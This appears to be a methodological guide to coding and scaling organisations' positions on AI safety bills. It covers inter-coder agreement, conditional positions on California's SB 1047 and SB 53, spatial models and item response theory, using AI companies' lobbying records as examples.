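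Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements as equally bad. That suits categories with no order, such as frames. Positions often do have an order. If one coder records "against" and the other "against unless amended", they have nearly agreed, whereas "against" and "for" is a serious conflict. Krippendorff's alpha can take this into account:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

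With ordinal distances, each disagreement counts for more the further apart the two categories are. The distance between two categories is the number of codes lying between them in the data, including half of the codes in each of the two end categories, and the formula squares it. Alpha also works with more than two coders and when some coders have skipped some documents. It is the better choice for a scale from strong opposition to strong support, or for a project in which five people each code part of the collection. (A weighted version of kappa handles ordered categories too, but only for two coders.)

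Krippendorff's rule of thumb is to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8. Studies should report kappa or alpha for each item, because an average can hide an item on which the coders were guessing.

### Two records of the same companies

Nobody seems to have published a double-coded dataset of AI companies' positions, but two public records overlap enough to approximate one. They are the policy engagement indicator in the Future of Life Institute's safety index and *AI companies' policy advocacy* (September 2025), a post drawn from AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's website tracking the conduct of AI companies.

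Both records consist of short prose entries rather than codes, so comparing them means translating each entry into "for", "against" or "neither". The table shows the result for the institute's November 2025 edition and Stein-Perlman's post, with the institute's code first. It leaves out positions that either record attributes to a company only through its trade associations, and cells for which the post has no position or remark from the company. A dash marks these. "Neither" covers both silence and declared neutrality.

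| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | for / neither | against / against | against / against | against / against | for / for |
| SB 53 | for / for | neither / against | – | neither / for | – |
| New York's RAISE Act | neither / against | – | – | – | – |
| Federal preemption | against / against | for / for | for / for | for / for | – |
| EU AI Act | – | against / against | against / against | against / against | – |

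The records agree on 12 of the remaining 16 cells, or 75%. The institute's codes are 6 for, 7 against and 3 neither, and Stein-Perlman's are 6, 9 and 1. Chance agreement is (6 × 6 + 7 × 9 + 3 × 1) / 256, or about 0.40, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.58.

This number is very weak evidence. Even if the 16 cells were a random sample of independent judgements, the usual 95% interval for kappa would run from about 0.2 to 0.9. Narrowing that to 0.1 on either side would take about 200 cells. The cells are not independent, since the same five companies recur, and not random, since both records cover the most prominent fights. The records are also not fully separate, because the institute uses AI Lab Watch's list of technical safety research elsewhere in its index, though its policy indicator does not cite the site.

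Kappa also depends on how the coder translates Stein-Perlman's descriptions into codes. In two cells, Stein-Perlman reported a remark without saying whether the company supported or opposed the bill. Anthropic's policy lead, Jack Clark, was "critical" of the RAISE Act, and Meta called SB 53 a step in the right direction. Dropping both cells raises kappa from 0.58 to 0.74, so a coder could report much higher agreement without rereading any documents.

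Ordinal alpha for the full table is higher still, at about 0.86, because all four disagreements are between "neither" and either support or opposition. This figure depends on treating "neither" as a midpoint between the two, which is reasonable for a company that declares itself neutral but wrong for one that has said nothing. In three of the four cases, the institute's "neither" meant that it had found no stance.

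### Why the records disagree

The most instructive disagreement is over OpenAI's position on SB 53. The institute entered "No public stance" in November 2025. Stein-Perlman called OpenAI's letter deceitful and wrote that the company opposed the bill. Both had apparently read Lehane's letter of 11 August 2025, since the institute described it in the same entry, under preemption.

The letter never mentions SB 53, but the bill was before the legislature when Lehane wrote that the EU code already creates requirements "similar to many being contemplated in California". The letter also says OpenAI intended to sign the EU code and had committed to working with the federal agency that tests AI models. OpenAI would have met either of the conditions Lehane proposed, so the state's own requirements would have added nothing to its duties. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand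 a chance* described the proposal as a free pass to ignore California's regulations.

The institute recorded no position on the bill because the letter says nothing about it, whereas Stein-Perlman coded the effect the request would have had on the bill. Under the rules above, the letter counts as explicit support for letting companies satisfy state law through other frameworks, and as inferred opposition to SB 53 as then drafted. The institute seems wrong to have filed it under preemption. Lehane asked California to choose to defer to federal and European arrangements, and preemption would take that choice away.

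Later evidence favours Stein-Perlman's inference. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Yet Becker's Hospital Review's *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures*, citing Politico, said that OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose the bill. Both reports can be true, because lobbying need not be public. A dataset of public positions should not code the lobbying as a public statement by OpenAI, but it can record the report in a separate column.

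How to code Meta's position depends on the period being coded. After SB 53 passed the legislature, the company said the bill was a step in the right direction but had areas for improvement. When Newsom signed it, a spokesperson called the law "a positive step", and KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* presented this as a developer supporting the effort. The institute still entered "No public stance". That is defensible for the period of the legislative fight, but the entry isn't labeled as covering only that period.

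The other two disagreements concern Anthropic. On SB 1047, the institute read the company's qualified letter to the governor as cautious support, while Stein-Perlman read it as neutrality. On the RAISE Act, Stein-Perlman noted Clark's criticism, while the institute wrote "N/A". If coders infer opposition to SB 53 from Lehane's letter, they have to consider whether Clark's criticism implies opposition to the RAISE Act. If they require explicit statements, Anthropic gets "no position" on the RAISE Act and OpenAI gets "no position" on SB 53. Using the strict rule for one company and the loose rule for the other would create an artificial difference between them.

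The institute also applies its rules unevenly. Its definition of the indicator counts participation in trade associations that lobby on safety, and its SB 53 entry for Google consists entirely of opposition by TechNet, an association that represents Google. A September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly lists both TechNet and CCIA, a technology trade association that Meta belongs to, as opposed unless amended. Under the rule applied to Google, Meta's entry should have reported CCIA's position. The 2026 edition, however, treats the two companies alike on Illinois's SB 315, citing CCIA's opposition for both.

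Changes in wording between editions also cause trouble. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute used the phrase "No publicly available information found" for both Anthropic and xAI on the EU AI Act. In November it used "N/A" for Anthropic and "No public stance" for xAI, which a reader could easily take to mean different things. The July edition also said outright that Google supported preemption. The November edition says only that Google wanted federal leadership on several issues and warned about state rules, so the Google code in the table relies on the July wording.

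Successive editions also do not count as repeated coding. The 2026 edition reprints most of the November entries as a recap, including "No public stance" for OpenAI and Meta on SB 53. The institute collected evidence until June 2026, so it could have added both companies' statements on the signed law. It could not have included OpenAI's August request to strengthen SB 53 or the September post *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), which promised continued support for state legislation until Congress acts. AI Lab Watch was last updated in September 2025, according to the institute, so it includes none of these statements.

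### Agreement on the wrong categories

Coders can agree perfectly while using categories that distort what stakeholders want. In the comparison above, the records list Google, Meta and OpenAI as against SB 1047, which adds three agreements to kappa. But Stein-Perlman also listed the positions that Google and Meta had registered with the legislature, which were "Oppose Unless Amended" and "Concerns" respectively. OpenAI wrote simply "OPPOSE" in its letter. A codebook with only "for", "against" and "neither" puts all three companies in the same category, however careful the coders are.

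The three agreements on the EU AI Act have the same weakness. According to both records, OpenAI, Google and Meta fought a set of obligations on general-purpose models, which "against the EU AI Act" describes poorly. The institute's 2026 edition shows that OpenAI and Google later signed the EU's code of practice and Meta declined to. A single item for the whole act would miss this difference.

The institute's grades pose a harder problem because its expert reviewers give each company a single letter grade for information sharing, based on ten indicators that range from publishing a model's instructions to supporting safety laws. A "C" describes a company that discloses selectively and takes mixed or neutral positions on regulation, so it is unclear what grade a company should get if it publishes a great deal but lobbies against every bill. The institute averages the grades and keeps the individual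 ones confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how far the reviewers agreed. Even high agreement would not show whether a company earned its grade through its disclosures or its positions on legislation.

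## Coding conditional and qualified support

A record with only "for" and "against" groups OpenAI's outright opposition to SB 1047 with the qualified positions of Google and Meta, even though legislators trying to save the bill would have treated the three companies differently.

A for-or-against code fails because stakeholders judge a bill against what they expect to happen without it, and they often leave that expectation unstated. In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the business association urged a veto partly because the bill would duplicate federal efforts, so it was comparing SB 1047 with federal policy at the time. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later, it was comparing that bill with waiting for Congress. A company can also oppose a bill because it expects a better one next year.

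The bill also changes, and BillSponsor's tracking page, *California Senate Bill 1047*, lists ten amended versions between 20 March and 22 August 2024. Some coalitions put the version in the heading of their letters. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) led a letter headed "OPPOSE – AS AMENDED MARCH 20, 2024", and a similar letter that the trade association SIIA (2024) posted in May names the 30 April text. The U.S. Chamber opposed the bill "as drafted" on 22 August, the day a new version came out, which leaves unclear which version it meant.

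Positions are easier to code when a stakeholder writes both before and after a bill is amended, but most stakeholders write only once. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) sent Governor Newsom their objections on 15 August, before an Assembly committee amended the bill. Four days later they wrote to the Assembly's speaker, credited the amendments with adding flexibility and clarity, and said that substantial problems remained. A coder can therefore assign them a position on each version.

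### The positions that California registers

Organisations can register a position on a California bill, and committee staff print the lists in their analysis of it. The labels have roughly these meanings, though the letter behind the label is always the better guide:

| Registered position | What it tells legislators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Pass the current text | Anthropic on SB 53 |
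| Support if amended | We don't support this text yet, but will if you make these changes | Anthropic on SB 1047, July 2024 |
| Neutral | We take no side, sometimes because you met our objections | |
| Concerns | We see problems but are not formally opposing the bill | Meta on SB 1047 |
| Oppose unless amended | We oppose this text and will stop if you make these changes | Google on SB 1047 |
| Oppose | Defeat the current text | OpenAI on SB 1047 |

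An organization that says it will "support if amended" is offering to back the bill once its changes are made, while "oppose unless amended" means only that it will drop its opposition. Even if a legislator accepts every change requested in an "oppose unless amended" letter, the organization may not publicly support the bill.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists 56 names under support, five under opposition and four under oppose unless amended. OpenAI, Google and Meta are on none of the lists. The names need some cleaning, since "Encode", "Encode AI Corporation" and "Encode Justice" are probably one organisation. The supporters also include the Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch, which keep the two records of company positions compared earlier. Their support for the bill does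 not make those records wrong, but it is a possible source of bias.

The staff warned that some advocates "may not have had time to update their positions", because the latest amendments had been published only the week before. Those amendments, and others made since the committee last voted on the bill, removed the independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A group that objected mainly to the audits could still be listed as an opponent after they had been removed.

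The warning does not apply to CalChamber, the trade association CCIA and TechNet. They explained their "oppose unless amended" position in a joint letter that discusses the 5 September text, so their position was current. The analysis quotes no letter from the five outright opponents, so a coder would have to find their letters and check the dates before treating them as opposed to the final bill.

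The joint letter is also hard to place on a scale from lax to strict. The three associations wanted the bill to cover small developers of powerful models, which would make it stricter, and to give companies at least 60 days to correct violations, which would make it more lenient. On the first request, they quoted the governor's own expert group, which had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size. The request could also have been a tactic, since covering small developers would have created new opponents of the bill. The coder should record both requests without inferring a motive.

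### SB 1047 from July to September 2024

On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) sent a "support if amended" letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic did not support the current version of the bill, dated 3 July. It promised support if the legislature made all of the company's proposed amendments, and said it "may or may not" support the bill if the legislature made only some.

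Anthropic mainly asked that developers be allowed to write their own safety plans, and that the state be able to sue before any harm had occurred only in narrow cases, such as false statements about a plan. A developer whose poor plan contributed to a catastrophe would share the liability. Anthropic also wanted to remove the bill's proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and a rule that cloud companies must identify large customers. It asked for narrower whistleblower protections and for 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours.

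The committee passed an amended bill in mid-August, and on 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom about it. The amendments removed the division, although another agency inherited some of its powers, and made the state's ability to sue before harm much narrower. The customer rule, the short reporting deadline and the broad whistleblower protections remained. Anthropic placed the new text "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but was "not certain of this". It set out pros and cons for the governor but did not ask him to sign. The next day the legislature published another version.

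Newspapers and researchers interpreted this letter in three ways. One of the two company records compared earlier lists Anthropic as neutral. The Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) uses "cautious support", as does the headline of THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) counted the company among the bill's supporters. Neutrality fits the absence of any request to sign, and cautious support fits the assessment of costs and benefits. Plain "support" is the hardest to defend because it omits Anthropic's doubts.

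Coders also need to record the dates of the other companies' statements. In June, Meta wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, about "significant concerns", including "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. In August, Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, joined two open-source AI organisations, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, in raising concerns about the bill "as currently written". Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that the decision was a "tough call" but that California "should probably pass" the bill (Fortune, 2024).

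| Stakeholder | Date in 2024 | Latest text at the time | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 25 June | 20 June | Concerns |
| Anthropic | 23 July | 3 July | Support if amended |
| Mozilla, Hugging Face, EleutherAI | 8 August | 3 July | Concerns |
| OpenAI | 21 August | 19 August | Oppose |
| Anthropic | 21 August | 19 August | Weak support, with no request to sign |
| Elon Musk (xAI) | 26 August | 22 August | Hedged support, with a call to pass the bill |
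| Google | During 2024 | Depends on the date of filing | Oppose unless amended |

None of the AI developers gave the bill unhedged support, and only OpenAI's opposition came without conditions.

In a table of leading voices on SB 1047, *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) wrongly lists OpenAI as "Pro", next to Anthropic. OpenAI had told Wiener that it opposed the bill, and both Reuters and the Los Angeles Times counted it among the critics.

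The only evidence for the entry is a shortened web address with no title or date, so a reader cannot tell from the table which document led to the error. There are two plausible but unconfirmed explanations. The researchers may have confused SB 1047 with AB 3211, a California bill on labelling AI-generated content that OpenAI backed in late August. Reuters' *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content* (2024) discussed both bills. The researchers also cite an article about employees of AI companies who supported SB 1047, and someone may have mistaken the employees' position for their employer's. A bill number, a date and a quotation beside the entry would have exposed either mistake.

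The error affects the paper's argument. Chun and colleagues describe large corporations as roughly split over the bill, and their table has two frontier AI companies on each side. Moving OpenAI to the correct column leaves three companies opposed and one in support. If Anthropic counts as neutral, the only frontier company support in their table comes through Musk, whom they list separately as an entrepreneur.

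### A spatial model of support

Political scientists often describe this kind of choice with a *spatial model*, which places policies and preferences on the same line. Suppose that 0 means no law on AI safety and 100 means the strictest law anyone has proposed. Each stakeholder has a preferred strictness *x*. It supports a bill at *b* over an alternative at *q* if the bill is nearer to what it wants:

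|*x* − *b*| < |*x* − *q*|

When the bill is stricter than the alternative, this means that *x* lies above the halfway point, (*b* + *q*) / 2.

If a bill has a strictness of 80 and the alternative is no law (0), the halfway point is 40, so a stakeholder that opposes the bill must want a strictness below 40. A company that wants 38 and a company that wants no law would both oppose it.

Suppose one opponent says it will drop its opposition if legislators amend the bill down to 40. It would then accept 40 over no law, so its preferred strictness must be at least 20, halfway between the two. Its "oppose unless amended" position narrows the range of its possible preferences from 0–40 to 20–40. A stakeholder that rejects every version probably prefers a strictness below that range. The California Chamber of Commerce seems to have taken that position on SB 1047. In its *Floor Alert* (2024) it said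 that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix the bill, and in a September letter the Chamber (2024) requested a veto, saying "there was no fixing this bill". A year later it registered "oppose unless amended" on SB 53. A for-or-against record would show the same opposition to both bills.

The conditional label still doesn't show whether a company would accept a partial amendment. Suppose legislators amend the bill only part of the way, to 60. The halfway point between the status quo and the bill is now 30, so a company at 25 still opposes the bill while a company at 35 supports it, although both filed "oppose unless amended" and asked for the same change. A company may also be bargaining, asking for 40 when it would accept 60.

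The range also depends on the alternative the coder assumes. If the company expects a federal law of strictness 30 to pass in any case, opposing the bill at 80 shows only that it wants less than 55, and accepting the amended bill at 40 shows that it wants at least 35. The same statement then implies a range of 35–55 instead of 20–40.

The model fits Anthropic's letters fairly well. On a strictness scale where no law is 0, the original SB 1047 might be at 80, Anthropic's own version at 40, and the August text at about 60. If the company wanted 32, it would reject the original, which is 48 points away, because no law is only 32 points away. It would firmly support its own version, 8 points away, and narrowly support the August text, 28 points away. That roughly matches how warmly Anthropic supported the August text. The numbers are invented, and the 60 relies on the letter's word "halfway",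 which refers to amendments, not strictness. If the company instead expected a bill at 35 the next year, it would prefer a veto. Whether Anthropic "supported" SB 1047 therefore depends partly on what it thought would follow a veto, and its letter does not discuss a successor bill.

SB 53, which followed, has several features that Anthropic had requested in July 2024. It lets developers decide what their safety plans contain, gives them 15 days to report most incidents, and leaves contractors out of its whistleblower protections. Anthropic supported it without conditions. This would have surprised someone who had coded the July letter as "does not support" without recording its conditions.

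The model also gives a reason for caution about accusations of hypocrisy. The Nation (2024) called the industry's fight against SB 1047 "a real mask-off moment" because the same companies had talked about the need for regulation. But a company that wants a strictness of 30 could sincerely ask for regulation when there is none and oppose a bill at 80. A company that asks for regulation only because it expects none would take the same public positions, so the model can't distinguish the two.

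The scale's biggest weakness is that it has only one dimension. In June 2024 CalChamber complained that developers could not know, before training a model, whether it qualified for an exemption from SB 1047. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the committee responded by proposing to abolish the exemption, which addressed the complaint but made the bill stricter. The same set of amendments made outside audits mandatory from 2028 but narrowed the requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. A coder who moves a bill down the scale after each round of amendments will often be wrong, because amendments do not always weaken a bill.

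### A record with separate fields

A coding record should therefore keep apart the things that a single label mixes together. This is how Anthropic's two letters on SB 1047 would look:

| Field | What the coder enters | 23 July 2024 | 21 August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | For, against or neither, judged on the text in print | Neither: withholds support | For, but inferred |
| Condition | The changes that would alter the direction | All of its proposed amendments | None |
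| Alternative assumed | What the stakeholder expects if the bill fails | Not stated | No timely action by Congress |
| Text version | The latest version the stakeholder could have read | 3 July | 19 August |
| Date | The date on the statement | 23 July | 21 August |
| Strength | Firm or hedged, with the words that show it | Firm: "committed to supporting" | Hedged: "likely", "not certain" |
| Can the addressee meet the condition? | Yes, no or unclear | Yes, by amending the bill | No condition |

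This record allows both careful readings of the August letter. Researchers who count only explicit positions can drop the inferred "for" and treat Anthropic as neutral, while those who accept inferences can treat it as a hedged supporter.

The field for the assumed alternative needs a "not stated" option, because the coder will be tempted to guess. The text version is easier to code. Official analyses usually print it at the top, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) does with "Version: March 20, 2024". For letters, the coder can compare the date with the list of versions.

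The coder fills in these fields item by item. EFF, a digital rights group, criticised SB 1047 in March 2024 but said it did not oppose the public computing cluster the bill would have created (EFF, 2024).

### Conditions that could hardly be met

Some conditions on support are closer to refusals. To identify them, the coder checks, in the last row of the record, whether the body the stakeholder is addressing could meet the condition by changing a text, and whether both sides could tell when it had. Anthropic's July letter easily passes this test because it named sections to delete, which a committee could do.

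The condition "a federal standard first" usually fails when the speaker is addressing a state, because state legislators cannot pass a federal law. In March and May 2024, the Chamber's coalition argued against California's bill on the grounds that the federal government was already addressing the issue. In its August alert, it called for a national approach and noted that many members had signed the White House's voluntary commitments. But voluntary commitments are not a standard, and the coalition's argument did not depend on any particular federal text. The right code is "against" the state bill, with "federal law" as the condition and "no" in the last field. The coalition's position on a strong federal law is a separate item, which should stay blank unless the coalition has said what such a law should contain.

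The federal alternative these opponents assumed also disappeared quickly. In August 2024, federal AI policy rested largely on an executive order by President Biden, which Fortune noted the next president could easily undo. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and CSIS describes the administration's policy since then as a consistent turn toward deregulation. The U.S. Chamber's claim that SB 1047 would duplicate federal efforts was about federal policy as it stood in 2024. Anyone using the letter as evidence of the Chamber's view on later state bills should first check whether the Chamber repeated the claim.

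An organization can prefer federal rules without making them a condition of its support for a state bill. Anthropic said in 2025 that federal rules would be best and endorsed SB 53 anyway. The Future of Life Institute recorded this preference as a departure from the company's earlier stance, but Anthropic had expressed the same view in its August 2024 letter to Newsom. It said then that catastrophic risks "might be best handled at the federal level" and worried that Congress would not act in time. A coder with a field for the alternative the speaker assumed would have made the same entry for both years and recorded no change.

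Some stakeholders oppose preemption unless federal law is at least as strict as state law. This condition is more reasonable, because they usually address it to Congress, which can write such a law. SB 53 includes a version of it, letting a state agency accept federal rules in place of its own if they are "equivalent or stricter". Checking whether Congress has met the condition is harder. The committee's analysis compares SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it. New York gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, compared with $1 million. But California required a transparency report for each new model and New York did not, so neither law was stricter in every respect.

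When a stakeholder supports preemption only if the federal law matches state law, the coder should record whether that means current state laws or future ones as well. If it means current laws, Congress could meet the condition by copying the toughest clause from each. If it includes future laws, no fixed set of federal duties would be enough. The federal law would have to leave stricter state rules in force, as in the "floor preemption" that Representative Trahan proposed. A stakeholder who sets the second condition opposes ordinary preemption but supports floor preemption, so the dataset should treat the two as separate items.

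Coders judge conditional support by whether the addressee could meet the condition, not whether it is likely to. Congress may well reject a strict law, but if coders marked every politically unlikely condition as a refusal, they would be recording their own forecasts instead of the stakeholder's position.

### Whether to collapse the categories to three

Researchers often merge all positions into "for", "neither" and "against", for good reasons. Coders disagree less about three categories than about six, and the line between "concerns" and "oppose unless amended" can depend on little more than how a lobbyist filled in a form. Other legislatures may not record conditional positions, so a comparison between states or with Congress may need the simpler code. That code is closer to the yes-or-no vote that legislators eventually take. Finer categories can also contain very few organisations, such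 as the four that registered "oppose unless amended" on SB 53.

The main argument against merging categories is that it can be done in more than one way, and the choice changes the counts even when no organisation has changed its position. If the question is what each organisation wants done with the bill as written, "oppose unless amended" belongs with the opponents, and the register for SB 53 has 56 organisations for and 9 against. If the question is which organisations' opposition legislators could remove, the conditional opponents belong in the middle, and the counts become 56 for, 4 in the middle and 5 against.

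Merging also distorts changes over time. In July 2024, Anthropic told legislators what changes to SB 1047 would win its support. It got many of them in August and moved partway towards support. Coding "support if amended" as support would hide this shift, making Anthropic appear to have favoured the bill all summer, while coding it as opposition would make the shift look like a complete reversal within a month.

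Coders should fill in the separate fields first. Analysts can then merge them into three categories, with the merging rule printed beside the result. Three categories are then fine for a table of positions on the day of a vote, but they are a poor basis for studying how amendments win support, because conditional positions are the most likely to change.

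## Combining coded positions into a scale

A scale combines a stakeholder's coded positions into one number. A researcher can then compare 300 organisations at once, see whether trade associations changed position after an amendment, or relate strictness to lobbying budgets. But the number doesn't show which clause a stakeholder objects to, and two stakeholders with the same score may disagree on most of the items.

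When six companies have taken positions on eight items, a table is better than a scale because readers can read all 48 cells. A table also suits a legislator who wants to know which clause is causing a bill to lose votes. A researcher can keep the detail even with many actors. Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, places Middle Eastern parties and public figures on sixteen separate axes and treats the familiar two-axis chart as one view of the data. A scale is most useful when there are too many rows to read, or when the question is about a general tendency such as strictness.

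### An invented example

The stakeholders and codes in this table are invented. A 1 means the stakeholder takes the stricter side on the item, a 0 means it takes the other side, and a dash means it has stated no position. "State laws stand" means opposing federal preemption.

| Stakeholder | Incident reporting | Published safety plans | Audits | Liability | Release approval | State laws stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
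| Advocacy group | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Consumer group | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Research institute | 1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Developer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open-source foundation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Trade association | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three methods give these scores. Their units differ, so only the order and the relative gaps are comparable across columns.

| Stakeholder | Average | Log ratio | Item response |
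|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy group | 1.00 | 2.56 | 1.35 |
| Consumer group | 0.83 | 1.30 | 0.93 |
| Research institute | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.00 |
| Developer | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Open-source foundation | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.38 |
| Trade association | 0.17 | −1.30 | −1.04 |

The research institute has the same record in all three cases, but it ties for first place on the average, comes third on the log ratio and comes fourth under item response theory.

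### The average of item scores

The average is the sum of a stakeholder's codes divided by the number of items on which it took a position. Anyone can check it by hand. It suits consultations with closed questions, such as the one on the European Commission's 2020 White Paper, because every respondent faces the same items.

An unweighted scale assumes that all items matter equally, so agreeing to publish a safety plan raises the score as much as agreeing to ask the government's permission before a release. The number of items the codebook gives each topic also unintentionally sets that topic's weight. If a researcher splits audits into a yearly compliance audit and an outside judgement of safeguards, as the FRONTIER Act does, audits count twice. Averaging within each topic before averaging across topics prevents this.

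Missing answers are a bigger problem. The institute's perfect score rests on one statement. If the developer had said nothing about release approval, its average would have risen from 0.50 to 0.60, so a company can look stricter by not mentioning what it opposes. Counting blanks as zeros is no better, because the institute would drop to 0.17, level with the trade association. Filling them with a midpoint creates what Gara calls a phantom centrist position, which pulls every average towards the middle. When blanks are left out, the usual safeguard is to require a minimum number of answers and print each stakeholder's count next to its score.

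Every stakeholder in the table supports incident reporting, so the item cannot distinguish between them. Without it, the institute has no score and the other five stay in the same order. Including it only raises the averages of the four stakeholders below the top and puts the institute level with the advocacy group.

### The log ratio

Lowe, Benoit and colleagues (2011), in *Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts*, proposed a different formula for party manifestos, in which trained coders had assigned each sentence to a policy category:

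position = log((for + 0.5) / (against + 0.5))

Here "for" and "against" are the numbers of statements on each side, and the logarithm is natural. The formula assumes that readers notice proportions. If a party had 50 sentences for European integration and 20 against, readers would barely notice a 21st against. If it had 10 for and 4 against, a fifth against would look more like a change of policy. The score changes by about 0.05 in the first case and 0.20 in the second.

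Lowe and colleagues designed this scale to fix two faults in older ones. One older scale subtracted the number of sentences on one side from the number on the other and divided by the length of the whole document. A manifesto of 200 sentences, with 100 right-wing and none left-wing, scored 50 out of 100. Adding 50 neutral sentences cut the score to 40, although the party's statements about left and right hadn't changed. In the same way, a letter about AI liability would score as more moderate if its author added a page on copyright. Another scale divided only by the number of sentences on the two sides, so five sentences all on one side got the same score as 500. The average in the invented example has this second fault because it is the same scale, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

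Adding 0.5 to each count avoids taking the logarithm of zero and pulls scores based on few statements towards zero. That pull is why the institute falls behind the consumer group. A score of zero means only that a stakeholder took each side equally often on this particular list of items, not that it is at the political centre. A list of harsher proposals would lower everybody's score.

The formula is harder to apply to lobbying than to manifestos, because a party writes one manifesto per election but an association can write as many letters as its staff can manage. Five statements against regulation and none for it give −2.40, while fifty against and none for give −4.62. That difference probably reflects the size of the policy team more than how lax a law the association wants. Counting each item once per stakeholder, as in the example, removes most of the problem. Lowe and colleagues measure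 an issue's importance separately. They add one to the number of statements on the issue, divide by the length of the text, and take the logarithm. Doing the same for stakeholders would keep the importance they give an issue out of their position scores.

The formula also needs two sides that people will defend. No party campaigns for pollution, so Lowe and colleagues paired environmental protection with economic growth. Hardly any company will write that it opposes AI safety, so a scale of statements for and against "safety" would put nearly everyone at one end. A scale can instead pair stricter duties on developers with lighter ones, since stakeholders disagree about those.

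Like the average, the log ratio gives every statement on a side equal weight, so the developer and the open-source foundation remain tied. *Scaling hand-coded political texts to learn more about left-right policy content* (Däubler and Benoit, 2022) instead uses a statistical model to estimate how strongly each category of statement is associated with left and right.

### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where a correct answer to a hard question says more about a student than a correct answer to an easy one. In its political version, the probability that a stakeholder supports an item is

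P(support) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*λx* − *α*)))

where *x* is the stakeholder's position, *λ* is the item's discrimination and *α* its difficulty. High difficulty means that only stakeholders at the strict end are likely to support the item. High discrimination means that support rises steeply as *x* increases, so the item separates strict stakeholders from lax ones well.

The formula follows from the spatial model used earlier for conditional support. Suppose a stakeholder dislikes a policy in proportion to the square of its distance from what it wants. Its preference for a bill at *b* over the alternative at *q* is then

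(*x* − *q*)² − (*x* − *b*)² = 2(*b* − *q*)*x* − (*b*² − *q*²)

Up to a constant for random error, the discrimination is 2(*b* − *q*) and the difficulty is *b*² − *q*². The expression is zero for a stakeholder halfway between the bill and the alternative, who is equally likely to support or oppose the bill. A bill that hardly differs from the alternative has low discrimination, because stakeholders have little reason to prefer one to the other.

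Six stakeholders are too few to estimate the items' properties, so suppose that a larger dataset has supplied them:

| Item | Discrimination | Difficulty | Chance of support at position 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | 1 | −1 | 73% |
| Audits | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Liability | 2 | 1 | 27% |
| Release approval | 1 | 2 | 12% |
| State laws stand | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |

For each possible position, the program multiplies the probabilities of the answers that a stakeholder gave. It then multiplies the result by a *prior*, the distribution of positions assumed before seeing any answers, here a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The stakeholder's score is the position where the product is highest.

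When stakeholders have answered the same items, their order depends only on the total discrimination of the items they support. The developer gets 1 for safety plans and 2 for audits, a total of 3. The foundation gets 1 for safety plans and 0.5 for state laws, a total of 1.5, so it ranks below the developer even though both support two items. This ranking is fair if a researcher accepts that support for state laws is only a weak indicator of strictness.

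Incident reporting has no row because support for it is unanimous, so the model cannot estimate its difficulty. A lower value always fits the data better. Such an item multiplies every likelihood by about 1, which barely affects the scores, so researchers drop it before fitting the model. This leaves the institute with no usable answers, and its score of 0.00 is just the centre of the prior, not evidence that it is moderate.

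### Interest groups and Congress

Lorenz, Furnas and Crosson (2020) explain in *Large‑N bill positions data from MapLight.org* that federal lobbying reports often name a bill but rarely show whether the group supported or opposed it. The transparency organisation MapLight collected these positions from testimony, press releases, open letters and news reports, the same kinds of source a study of AI policy would use. Its data contain some 130,000 positions from 2005 to 2018.

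Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz (2020), in *Polarized Pluralism*, placed over 2,600 groups and 950 members of Congress on one scale by treating groups' positions on bills and legislators' votes on the same bills as answers to the same items. The groups varied widely and showed little conservative skew overall, but a conservative bias appeared when the researchers gave more weight to groups that spent more on campaign contributions and lobbying. An unweighted average of AI stakeholders' positions could mislead in the same way, since it counts a trade association with a large budget the same as a three-person non-profit.

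In *The Multiplicity of Factions*, McAlister, Crosson and colleagues (2023) applied a more demanding model to the MapLight data. They kept only groups with at least 15 positions, including some on each side and some in each chamber, and only bills with at least 15 positions, which left 820 groups. Without such a strict rule, a group that rarely states a position, like the institute, would end up near zero whether or not it is centrist.

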